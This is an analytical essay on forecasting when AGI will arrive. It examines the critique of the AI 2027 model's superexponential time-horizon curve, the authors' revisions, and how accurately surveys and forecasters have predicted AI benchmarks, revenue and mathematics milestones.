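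As $n$ grows, $0.9^n$ shrinks towards zero, so the total never exceeds $10d$. If the first doubling takes 4 months, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months, whatever its starting value. With the original first doubling time of 4.5 months, that happens around the end of 2028. titotal found that the equation gives a complex number for 2030.

In the previous section's example, an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours has to grow to 2,000 hours, a working year. The first doubling takes four months on both curves.

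| Starting horizon | Doublings needed | Months on a plain exponential | Months on the superexponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 hours | 9.3 | 37.3 | 25.0 |
| 19 minutes (ten times shorter) | 12.7 | 50.6 | 29.5 |
| A hundredth of a second (a million times shorter) | 29.3 | 117.1 | 38.2 |

If the true starting horizon is ten times shorter than METR's figure, the forecast reaches the target 13 months later on the plain exponential but only about four and a half months later on the superexponential. Even a millionfold error delays the superexponential date by only 13 months. Switching curves with the same data moves the date by a year. The choice of curve therefore matters more than a very large error in the measurement that the forecast is supposed to be based on.

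A Reddit user tried something similar on the real model, changing the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The median moved to 2035, because about half of the runs didn't use the superexponential curve, but the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still the middle of 2026. Lifland replies that anyone who lowers the starting horizon that far should also lower the probability that growth is already superexponential, since the arguments for such growth are stronger at long horizons. That is reasonable, but it means that whoever runs the model has to correct its error by hand.

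The same property hid a large disagreement between the two forecasters. Lifland's required horizon was about 80 times as long as Jurkovic's. That difference would put their dates more than two years apart on a plain exponential, using their other central estimates and before any speed-up from AI research. On the superexponential curve, the gap is less than eight months.

Titotal accepts that none of this proves the curve wrong. An equation that breaks down eventually can still be a good approximation for a few years. But a modeller should have some reason to choose this curve over the many others that grow faster than an exponential.

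Lifland and Jurkovic's main reason was that long tasks may not be much harder than slightly shorter ones. A person who can manage a one-month project can probably manage a two-month one, whereas going from one day to two may require new skills. An AI that outperforms people at tasks of every length might even be said to have an infinite horizon. They weren't sure about this last step, because METR measures how often an AI succeeds, not whether it does better than a person. Even an excellent system would have a finite horizon if it failed more often as tasks got longer.

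titotal doubts that longer tasks get easier in this way, especially for AI that learns from examples. The internet is full of tutorials for short programming jobs, and an amateur can get through a week's work by following them, but a year-long project usually takes someone with years of experience. The recent acceleration in METR's data doesn't settle the question either. It could be the start of a superexponential curve, a permanent move to a faster exponential, or a temporary boost from new training methods.

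Later evidence has not settled which view is right. Redwood Research argues that superexponential growth is well under way on software tasks that are easy to check, because an AI that keeps noticing and fixing its own mistakes can keep working almost indefinitely. In December 2025, however, Kokotajlo was leaning against interpreting the faster trend as superexponential. Progress had also sped up on other benchmarks, including some where nobody expects superexponential growth, and a surge in reinforcement learning could explain all of these increases.

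### What the past data can support

A modeller could also justify a curve by showing that it fits past data. METR's graph had only 11 data points at the time, and titotal found two curves that fitted them almost equally well. Both grow faster than an exponential and have three adjustable numbers. By 2030, one reaches an infinite horizon and the other reaches a horizon of a few months. The data don't show which curve is right, so the forecast depends on which one the modeller chooses.

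The curves in the *AI 2027* model fitted the historical data worse than either. With the speed-ups from AI research included and every input at its central value, the superexponential version missed the data. The "exponential" version, which those speed-ups also bent upwards, matched it only loosely. When titotal ran the formula for the speed-ups backwards, it implied that the pace of research had risen from 0.6 times the 2024 pace in 2022 to 1.1 times in 2025, but Jurkovic's own estimate was that AI tools had made algorithmic progress only 3% to 30% faster.

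To show how much freedom a modeller has, titotal drew six curves through the data and worked out when each would reach the horizons that Jurkovic and Lifland chose.

| Assumption about growth | Jurkovic's 1.5 months | Lifland's 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% less time | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| *AI 2027* superexponential, with speed-ups | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
| The 2024–25 pace continues | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
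| Growth speeds up gradually | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| The average pace since 2019 continues | 2031 | 2035 |
| Growth levels off at 10 hours | Never | Never |

titotal doesn't endorse any of the six or consider them equally likely. Some of them fit only if the forecaster has an excuse for ignoring part of the data, but the excuses are the kind that people do make, such as that GPT-2's horizon was too short to mean anything. The two steepest curves have already failed, since no AI in mid-2026 had a horizon anywhere near a month and a half. That still leaves everything from 2027 to never.

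### The mistakes and the authors' reply

Some of titotal's objections concerned plain mistakes. The authors had publicised a graph of the superexponential trend that didn't come from their model. Its caption gave a 15% reduction per doubling instead of 10%, and the graph left out the two earliest AI systems, which would have made the fit look worse. Scott Alexander, one of the scenario's authors, had called the graph the prediction of *AI 2027*, and Kokotajlo had compared new results with it. Lifland checked it against actual model runs and agreed that it wasn't representative.

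Another argument for superexponential growth was that companies now release new AI sooner after training it. But this counts against superexponential growth, because if the older systems existed long before their release, true progress was slower than the release dates suggest. Lifland agreed to remove the argument.

For the second method, Lifland and Jurkovic fitted a curve to past RE-Bench scores, which put mastery of the benchmark between early 2026 and early 2027. But the simulation used the forecasters' own ranges, and Lifland's ran from September 2025 to January 2031. titotal at first criticised the write-up for omitting these ranges, then found them in a table and apologised. The write-up still gave the impression that the fitted curve determined the result.

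One of the technical objections failed. titotal used a computer to fit the ceiling of the RE-Bench curve and found that AI had almost reached it, which implied that a superhuman coder would never arrive. The authors replied that existing solutions to the tasks already scored about twice that ceiling. Their own ceiling was a guess, but it was based on what people can actually do, so it was better than a fit known to be false.

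Lifland replied for himself and Kokotajlo. They conceded several mistakes and gave titotal a $500 reward, but kept their main conclusion that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. Lifland's updated models still gave a 25% to 40% chance by the end of 2027, and more than 10% without the superexponential curve. He called the exact form of that curve "fairly arbitrary" but found titotal's alternative less plausible. He agreed that more testing against data would be good, but said it wasn't yet feasible for a model that included every important factor.

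Their broader defence was that the model was the "least bad" one available. Anyone with an opinion about AGI has a model, usually an unstated one. Publishing a model lets others see where its numbers come from and correct them, as titotal had just done. Zvi Mowshowitz praised the critique but argued in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts* that most rival forecasts would do even worse under the same scrutiny.

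That may well be true, but the best model available can still be too weak to rely on. Some readers objected that if the answer depends heavily on a few numbers chosen by feel, the modeller might as well draw the graph by hand. Others defended the calculation as a sanity check that a view formed on other grounds doesn't conflict with known trends. But someone who can choose the curve as well as the inputs can make almost any view pass that check.

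There is some evidence that the modelling changed the forecasters' opinions. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists their past medians with the reasons they gave at the time. In December 2024 Lifland's median for AGI moved from 2035 to 2032, partly because early versions of the model gave earlier dates than he expected. In February 2025 Kokotajlo's moved later, from 2027 to 2028, mainly because of the argument behind the second method. He added that he probably found it convincing because recent events had already shaped his intuitions. Lifland also says he probably tuned the inputs to fit his beliefs to some extent, though he tried not to.

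titotal's strongest complaint was about people who make life decisions on the basis of such a model. Defenders replied that ignoring it is a decision too. Someone who carries on as before is relying on an unstated forecast that nothing much will change, and if AGI is near, that could be the more expensive mistake. This is a good argument for taking early AGI seriously. It does little for the model itself, because a rough belief that AGI could arrive within a few years is enough to justify most precautions, and that belief doesn't depend on whether each doubling takes 10% less time than the last.

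### What moved the team's dates

Lifland had already begun to revise the model in May 2025, and Lifland and Jurkovic list the effect of each change. The median of the simpler method moved from August 2027 to February 2029. Changes to the model's form mattered far more than extra randomness in its inputs. The largest change, a better treatment of diminishing returns (research gets harder as the easy ideas run out), added 13 months. Letting superexponential growth begin later in some runs added another five. Adding uncertainty to the 10% moved the median by only one month.

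The same was true of the AI Futures Model, which replaced it in December. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) compares the two using Lifland's central inputs. The old model gave January 2027 for a superhuman coder on the superexponential curve and September 2028 on the exponential one. The new model gave December 2031. The paper breaks down the difference of about five years between the old superexponential date and the new date as follows.

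| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| Less help from AI in research before the superhuman coder | About 2 years |
| New estimates of other inputs, mostly for time horizons | About 1 year |
| Slower projected growth in compute and research staff | About 1 year |
| Experiments now need compute | About 1 year |

The first row includes both the correction for diminishing returns and the fix for a bug in the old formula for how much AI would speed up research, the same part of the model that gave implausible results when titotal ran it backwards. Only about 0.6 of the five years came from new measurements, which showed 80% horizons growing more slowly than Lifland had expected. The last row illustrates structural uncertainty. The old model left out experiment compute, so randomly varying its inputs could not have shown that the omission shifted the forecast by a year.

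The new model's dates still depend on assumptions about the curve. With Kokotajlo's inputs, replacing the superexponential trend with a plain exponential delayed the Automated Coder, the model's milestone for automated programming, by five years, to 2034. Also using the faster doubling time of about four months seen in recent data brought the date forward to 2030. Much of the disagreement about the curve's shape can therefore become disagreement about which years of data to use.

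The authors' own forecasts, which include adjustments for what the model leaves out, changed less than its output:

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| January 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
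| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |

As AI Futures Project explains, several newspapers that reported the January figures as a retreat from a confident prediction of 2027 had compared two different statistics. In the old model, 2027 was one of the most likely single years for a superhuman coder to arrive, but the median was later because a long tail of runs extended into the 2030s and beyond. Comparing that year with the new median makes the change look bigger than it was. "The median" is also ambiguous, because the middle result of thousands of random runs can differ a good deal from the result of one run with every input at its median. The authors' dates had still moved a long way on any measure, and they say they hadn't displayed their old medians prominently.

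In April 2026 the dates moved earlier again, this time mostly because of evidence. Kokotajlo and colleagues switched to METR's newer set of tasks, added results for new AI systems, and cut their estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 (Kokotajlo) or 4.5 (Lifland). If the doubling time stays constant, cutting it from 5.5 months to 4 brings the date forward by 15 months over ten doublings. Kokotajlo also shortened the required horizon, which removes about 1.6 doublings, or another six months. But Lifland's date moved at least as far without that change, so the shorter doubling time was probably the main cause.

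In August, Lifland and colleagues made a big change to their model's structure by adding coding uplift and revenue, but their dates shifted by only about half a year. The November revision came from new evidence rather than another change to the equations. Because they assume the fastest feasible development, the dates leave out some of what a reader might call uncertainty about AGI, such as the possibility of a pause or a new law.

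The team moved its dates later in 2025 because of corrections to its modelling, then earlier in 2026 because of new evidence. All of Lifland's later medians fall within the 80% range he gave for a superhuman coder in April 2025, which ran from 2026 to beyond 2050. That range has held up much better than any single date, though one so wide was likely to include his later medians.

### Brain estimates and independent checks

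Cotra's *biological anchors* model depends on different uncertain assumptions, including estimates of the brain's computing power, which vary by several orders of magnitude depending on what researchers measure and how. Sarma and colleagues warn that the model's dates are highly sensitive to such inputs, and that people who start with different beliefs about the brain may not change their minds at all after seeing the calculation.

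The faster effective compute grows, the fewer years an error in the compute requirement adds to or subtracts from the forecast. If AGI needs ten times as much compute as assumed, it arrives 1.8 years later at the 3.6-fold annual growth that Cotra's projections implied, and just under a year later at the actual rate of about 10.7-fold. If the brain is ten times as powerful as Cotra assumed, the requirement rises by more than a factor of ten, because a larger network also needs more training examples. If the number of examples rises in proportion to the size of the network, the requirement is a hundred times higher and the delays double.

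The assumed delay before a network gets feedback on its performance matters even more. Lengthening it from one second to one year pushes the forecast back 13 years at the slower growth rate and 7 at the faster one. Rapid growth therefore makes the biological guesses matter less than they seemed to in 2020, as long as the growth continues and the brain is a sensible guide. Trying different values for the brain's computing power doesn't account for the possibility that the brain is a poor guide.

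Outside checks could catch some of these problems, but there have been few. Sarma and colleagues report that single teams or individuals produce most of the influential models, and that independent researchers haven't systematically tried to reproduce the results, look for coding errors or test other assumptions. Critics wrote thoughtful responses to Cotra's central assumptions but didn't rebuild the model. Climate scientists and economists can compare the work of many competing groups. For AGI, the nearest equivalents are METR's simpler rival to the AI Futures Model and a critique of only one part of *AI 2027*, which titotal wrote in their spare time.

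Sarma and colleagues rate signals for robustness, meaning how consistent and independent each one is. They rate predictions of a specific date "low" because these predictions are very sensitive to their inputs and have no track record. They rate trends in compute "high".

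## How accurate have forecasts of AI progress been?

People have been publishing dates for human-level AI since the 1950s. In *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) collected 95 of these dates and compared the 62 they labelled as expert with the 33 from non-experts. Of the expert dates, 21 (34%) were 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made, as were 13 (39%) of the non-expert dates. The 15 predictions that had already failed followed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that the experts' predictions were no more useful than the non-experts'. They did not find this surprising, because people develop good judgement when they quickly find out whether they were right, and AGI forecasters do not get that feedback.

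The comparison between experts and non-experts rested on a spreadsheet mistake. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains that the column taken to identify experts recorded how each person had arrived at a date. Ray Kurzweil and Hans Moravec appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accept the correction. When Armstrong sorted the predictions by profession, 54% of those from AGI researchers were for dates 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% of those from other AI researchers and 13% of those from people who were neither researchers nor futurists.

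The groups did make different predictions, but that doesn't show which was more accurate. Until AGI arrives, a predicted date can only be proven wrong by being too early. A prediction of AGI by 1980 has already failed, but a prediction of AGI by 2150 can't fail this way for more than a century. There are also reasons to expect a real bias towards early dates. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* suggests that optimists are more likely to become experts and that optimistic predictions are more likely to be published.

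Forecasts of smaller milestones are easier to check, and the older ones have a mixed record. In 2016, 352 AI researchers predicted dates for 32 milestones, and Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* judged those dates "just right" at first glance. But progress in language models in 2022 and 2023 surprised both researchers and superforecasters, according to a post that the journalist Kelsey Piper co-drafted. In a Metaculus tournament with cash prizes, forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in compute, research publications and, to a lesser extent, economic measures, according to an analysis published by Open Philanthropy.

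### A survey about 2025

In the winter of 2024–25, AI Digest, which publishes explainers about AI, asked people to forecast where AI would be at the end of 2025. According to its *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025), 421 people took part. Epoch AI analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project.

Most respondents came through the AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X. Nearly three-quarters said they had worked on or studied AI, but most of those had five years' experience or less. Half expected HLMI by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that it would lead to something as bad as human extinction. This group should therefore have been more likely than most to overestimate AI progress in 2025.

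| Question | Value when asked | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning research tasks (human experts = 1) | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing problems in real software | 55%, later 72% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 2%, later 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
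| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath appear very accurate partly because of luck. OpenAI announced its o3 model in the middle of the survey, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to about 25%. The median forecast was about 30% below the eventual result before the announcement and about 10% above it afterwards, so the near-perfect 40% combined forecasts that were too low with others that were too high. The RE-Bench result came from Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks, and Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 could plausibly have scored higher.

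On Cybench, some respondents ignored the existing trend, and others thought companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores. Forecasts of revenue were further off. The survey's starting figure was out of date, since the three companies' annualised revenue was probably about $6.4 billion by the end of 2024. But many people who explained their forecasts expected revenue to double or triple in a year, and it grew 4.8-fold. Even tripling the correct starting figure would have given only $19.2 billion.

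The respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings for its models. Their median probabilities were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. All three ratings went up. These forecasts have a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time. Three questions are too few to judge anyone's accuracy, but the 30% forecast reflects a specific mistake. Respondents doubted that AI could give novices meaningful help with such weapons, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 seems to have been able to by the end of the year.

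Respondents could also give ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. Across all seven questions in the table, about 77% of the 906 ranges contained it, close to the ideal 80%, but on revenue only 58% did. The large total is a little misleading because the ranges were tested against just seven outcomes.

People who expected HLMI by 2030 tended to forecast faster progress on benchmarks than those who expected it later. The two groups' forecasts were about equally accurate. Those who expected HLMI later did slightly better, but the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.39).

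### The expert panel and Todd's review

Respondents in the AI Digest survey were roughly right about benchmarks in 2025. The forecasts that LEAP collected for 2026 have done worse.

In its April and May 2026 survey, LEAP asked respondents to predict the longest 80% time horizon any AI would reach by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert predicted 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a horizon of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

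The experts' figure is consistent with horizons doubling about every seven months, as in METR's original estimate. METR's newer estimate of 4.3 months would have given nearly 6 hours by the end of the year. The panellists may have reached their numbers in some other way, but their forecast implied that growth would soon slow to its earlier rate.

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd describes making a milder version of the same mistake. Todd, who writes about AI and joined the LEAP panel in August 2025, compared 18 months of forecasts, including his own, with what had happened by October 2026.

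| Question | Forecast | What had happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming) score, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

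Todd was more optimistic about AI than most of the panel on both benchmarks, so the typical panelist's forecast was even further off. He did better on time horizons. His forecast of 6 hours by the end of 2026 still seemed on track in October. Three of his five formal forecasts were within his stated ranges so far, and the other two predicted much slower progress than occurred.

He gives two reasons for the misses. In early 2025 it wasn't clear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often picked a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also thought in percentage points when he should have thought in multiples. On a steady trend, the same amount of progress that takes a benchmark score from 2% to 4% may later take it from 10% to 20%, rather than to 12%.

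Todd found that superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI progress the most, and that experts underestimated it by less. Company leaders were the main group to overestimate it, though Todd says only slightly. Developments they predicted within six months took between six and eighteen. But taking three times as long as predicted is a large error, and the delay grows with the length of the forecast. In March 2025, Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. Anthropic's definition, quoted in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, includes matching or exceeding Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. If Todd's ratio held for a forecast of that length, powerful AI could arrive anywhere from early 2027 to about 2031.

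### Famous mathematics problems

The most striking miss was in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers answered a new round of the survey that had produced the 2047 forecast for HLMI. According to Todd, their median forecast was that AI would solve a famous open math problem in about 2054, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a $1 million prize.

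In September 2026, OpenAI announced an AI solution to the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. By October, AI had solved hundreds of other open problems. In November, the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium Prize problem and perhaps the most famous of all, was proved with AI. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) write in *Mathematics of the Future* that AI can now produce a decent new result within an hour, with little or no help from a mathematician.

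More recent forecasts were better, but still underestimated the speed of progress. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports that in 2025 LEAP's median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. Todd gave only a 7% chance of this happening by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to expect such rapid progress. The AI critic Gary Marcus called his July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

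Todd's 7% gets a terrible Brier score of 0.86. LEAP's 60% gets a respectable 0.16, but only because the score doesn't reflect that the event came about fourteen years before the deadline. The survey's median of 2054 is harder to score because it leaves a 50% chance for all the years before it, including 2026. Still, a typical researcher can't have put much of that probability on the first two years.

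The reasons behind these forecasts matter more than the scores. In 2012, Armstrong and Sotala used the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a problem where nobody could predict when it would be solved, because it needed a new insight and not just a predictable amount of work. They suspected that it wasn't close to being solved. Todd similarly expected a gap between answering hard questions with known answers, such as those in FrontierMath, and having original ideas. This was reasonable, but the gap turned out to be small in mathematics. Forecasters who expect AGI to take decades because it needs rare insights now have less reason to, although mathematics is unusually well suited to AI because a computer can check a proof.

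### *AI 2027* against events

*AI 2027* predicted unusually fast progress and included enough numbers to be checked. Its authors have graded it twice. For each number, they estimated the pace of actual progress as a percentage of the scenario's pace, so 50% means that events are taking twice as long as predicted.

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) found that overall progress was about 65% as fast as the *AI 2027* scenario predicted. The scenario had the best SWE-bench Verified score rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, whereas the scenario's leading company reached that value in June. Revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, at about $20 billion for OpenAI compared with a predicted $18 billion. It was far ahead by September 2026, when the scenario had its largest AI company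 earning $38 billion a year and Anthropic was earning about $65 billion, according to Todd.

The overall score depends a good deal on how the graders average the predictions. Seven of the 15 were about compute, which was growing mostly on schedule. Averaging within categories first, so that compute counted only once, gave between 58% and 66%. Averaging the individual predictions gave 75%, and their median was 84%. The authors sensibly preferred the lower figures, though these were less flattering to them, because they think compute is a weaker indicator of AI progress than the other categories.

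In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues raised the grade to between 70% and 90%. Some of the rise may have come from dropping the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the SWE-bench miss, and the compute predictions for late 2025. Their worst remaining miss was their prediction of how prominent AI would become in public opinion. They had also expected China to merge its AI projects into a national effort by mid-2026, but saw no sign that it had.

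The estimates of how much AI speeds up AI research are the least reliable part of the grading. Progress on this measure looked very slow at first, mostly because the team had lowered its estimate of how useful AI was in early 2025, as one of them explained in a reply at Second Thoughts. Then in November 2026 Lifland and colleagues concluded from METR's rough estimate for Anthropic that the speed-up was five months ahead of the scenario. Because the measure went from far behind the scenario to ahead of it within three months, it isn't yet good enough for grading forecasts.

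*AI 2027* arguably somewhat overestimated the pace of capabilities progress and underestimated revenue growth. But its authors' median dates were later than the scenario's. If progress continued at 75% of the scenario's pace, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027, earlier than any of the three medians the team published in August. The scenario could therefore prove too early and the team's more cautious forecasts too late.

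### Have forecasters really been too slow?

Since 2025, most forecasters have underestimated AI's abilities and greatly underestimated its revenue. They have been more accurate about the wider economy: Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there hasn't been one. This is only weak evidence of skill, since a forecast of "no big change" is usually right in any given year and requires no knowledge of AI. But it is evidence against the assumption that rapid gains on benchmarks would quickly transform the economy.

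Scoring the forecasts before their deadline exaggerates how often they underestimated progress. A forecast that AI will score 32% by the end of 2026 is already wrong if AI reaches 94% in September, but a revenue forecast for the same date, such as Todd's $225 billion for the leading AI companies, can't be judged too high until the year is over. A review in October will therefore find plenty of forecasts that were too low and hardly any that were too high. The AI Digest survey avoids this problem because its questions all had the same deadline and the graders waited for it. Its benchmark forecasts were too low on Cybench and OSWorld, too high on SWE-bench Verified, and about right on the other two. That's a much weaker pattern of underestimation than Todd's, though the survey covers an earlier year. The survey's revenue forecast was too low by almost half.

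The choice of questions can even reverse the result. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 of what it calls the loudest public predictions. Five had been settled by September 2026, and the only one that had come true was that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The misses included Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Geoffrey Hinton's that AI would soon make radiologists obsolete. A prediction usually has to be extreme to get that much attention, so a list of famous ones will include many that were too early. LEAP's list is fairer because everyone answers the same questions, but many of them are about benchmarks, which researchers design to be hard for current AI and developers then work to beat.

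The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, lists 69 predictions from 2018 to 2025, of which 33 came true, 13 partly came true and 23 failed. Many of the failed predictions were right about the direction but too early, such as the 2023 prediction that someone would spend more than $1 billion on training a single model within a year. Up to 2024, predictions about companies and products did twice as well as those about investment or geopolitics. These results don't show whether the forecasters were calibrated, because they didn't give probabilities for their predictions.

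The report's own writers decide what counts as "partly". Todd and the *AI 2027* team also graded their own forecasts, and the AI Futures Project helped write up the AI Digest's survey. Self-grading matters less when the outcome is a published number, because readers can see that 94% is more than 32% without relying on Todd's judgement. It matters more for vague predictions and for choosing which predictions to include.

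A more serious problem is that the misses aren't independent. FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro, time horizons and the open mathematics problems all depend on the same models, and revenue partly does too. Todd's explanation for his misses is largely one wrong guess, about whether the faster trend would last, repeated on several questions. A standard formula shows how much this matters. If the errors on $n$ questions all vary equally and each pair has a correlation of $\rho$, their average is as informative as that of

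$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent questions. Ten questions with a correlation of 0.5 are worth fewer than two. No one has measured the real correlation, but it could easily be that high.

Forecasters underestimated AI between 2025 and 2026. Revenue is the best evidence of this because the errors were large and developers can't train for it as they can for a test. But forecasters mostly made one mistake about one burst of progress, which doesn't mean they will underestimate the next one. Shifting every forecast earlier to compensate could make forecasts too early if progress slows. Forecasters also don't underestimate technology in general. *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that they overestimated progress in climate technology in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a large forecasting contest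 that began in 2022.

### Dates that move back and forth

Forecasters have moved their dates for AGI both earlier and later. In 2023 and 2024, most people who regularly published a date moved it earlier. Sarma and colleagues note that the median date for high-level machine intelligence in large surveys of researchers also moved earlier, from 2060 in 2022 to 2047 a year later. In 2025, many forecasters moved their dates later, including Kokotajlo, Lifland, the Metaculus community, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and the prominent forecaster Peter Wildeford. Todd was an exception. The direction reversed again in the first four months of 2026, when a comparison of well-known forecasters found none who moved their date later. These people use different definitions of AGI and sometimes change their own, so only the direction of the changes is worth much.

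Changing a forecast isn't a fault, but a forecaster shouldn't be able to predict the direction of the change. Suppose someone gives a 50% chance of AGI by 2035 and expects, with 80% confidence, that next year's news will raise this to 55%. Then the other 20% of the time it must fall to 30%, because the average of the possible future forecasts has to equal today's:

$$0.8 \times 55\% + 0.2 \times 30\% = 50\%$$

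A forecaster who expects their later forecasts to average more than 50% should already forecast more than 50%. A run of small revisions in one direction is therefore suspicious, unless the forecaster saw a smaller chance of a large revision in the other direction throughout.

The rule applies to the probability of AGI by a fixed year, not to the median date, which most people publish. Someone who thinks AGI has a constant 5% chance of arriving each year has a median about 14 years away. After a year without AGI, the median is still 14 years away, so the published date moves a year later even though the forecaster hasn't made a mistake or changed their mind. This could explain some of the movement in 2025, but not shifts of several years.

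Forecasters' dates moved later and then earlier, so no simple rule such as "always shift your date in the same direction" would have worked in both years. The swings could be a sensible response to mixed news, or an overreaction in which people treat a few disappointing months as a slowdown and a few impressive releases as a takeoff. If forecasters are overreacting, they should respond less to each new model and stay closer to their long-run view. Two swings are too few to tell, especially when everyone is watching the same releases. The AI Futures team moved its dates earlier three times in 2026, in April, August and November, but three moves in the same direction would happen a quarter of the time by chance.

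LEAP provides better data on how forecasts change than scattered public forecasts do, because it can ask the same people the same question again. In 2025 and again nine months later, 264 experts and superforecasters rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale where credit cards are a 7 and electricity is an 8. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. If the superforecasters' average keeps rising by similar amounts, they are probably adjusting too slowly, and those who already expect the average to rise should raise their estimates now.

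## Does accuracy on short-range questions show whom to trust on long-range ones?

Forecasters' track records come almost entirely from questions that resolve within a year or two, but a forecast of whether humanity survives AI may take most of a century to resolve. If the people who did best on short-range questions were also the best on long-range ones, anyone could find the most reliable long-range forecasts by looking up those records. The Forecasting Research Institute set out to test this in 2022 with the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament.

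### The tournament

From June to October 2022, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts forecast the risks to humanity from AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and other threats, along with dozens of smaller questions whose answers would be known sooner. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in separate groups of superforecasters and experts. Each group of superforecasters then merged with a group of experts for another round of debate, after which everyone submitted new forecasts. The organisers paid bonuses to people who wrote persuasive arguments and accurately predicted what the other participants would forecast.

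According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause, and the median superforecaster gave 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

Participants were paid to argue for four months, but few changed their minds. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) say this would be puzzling if participants were carefully weighing evidence, but less so if they were looking for support for what they already believed. Forecasters also don't have to fear being embarrassed by the result of a question about 2100.

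The experts weren't a typical sample of their fields. About 42% of them had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which has long worried about extinction from AI, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. One reader of the announcement pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The 3% estimate therefore comes from people willing to spend months debating extinction risks, and other AI researchers might give a different number.

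### The first 38 answers

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had settled. On four measures of AI progress, both groups had given low probabilities to what happened, as the Forecasting Research Institute reports:

| AI result | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
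| QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

If the four results were independent, multiplying the ratios between the two columns would give a combined ratio of about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour. But the same run of progress in language models produced all four, so together they may provide little more evidence than one result, which would favour the experts by about 3 to 1.

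In climate technology, by contrast, both groups expected too much progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The superforecasters expected less change than the experts in both AI and climate technology, which made them less accurate than the experts on AI but more accurate on climate.

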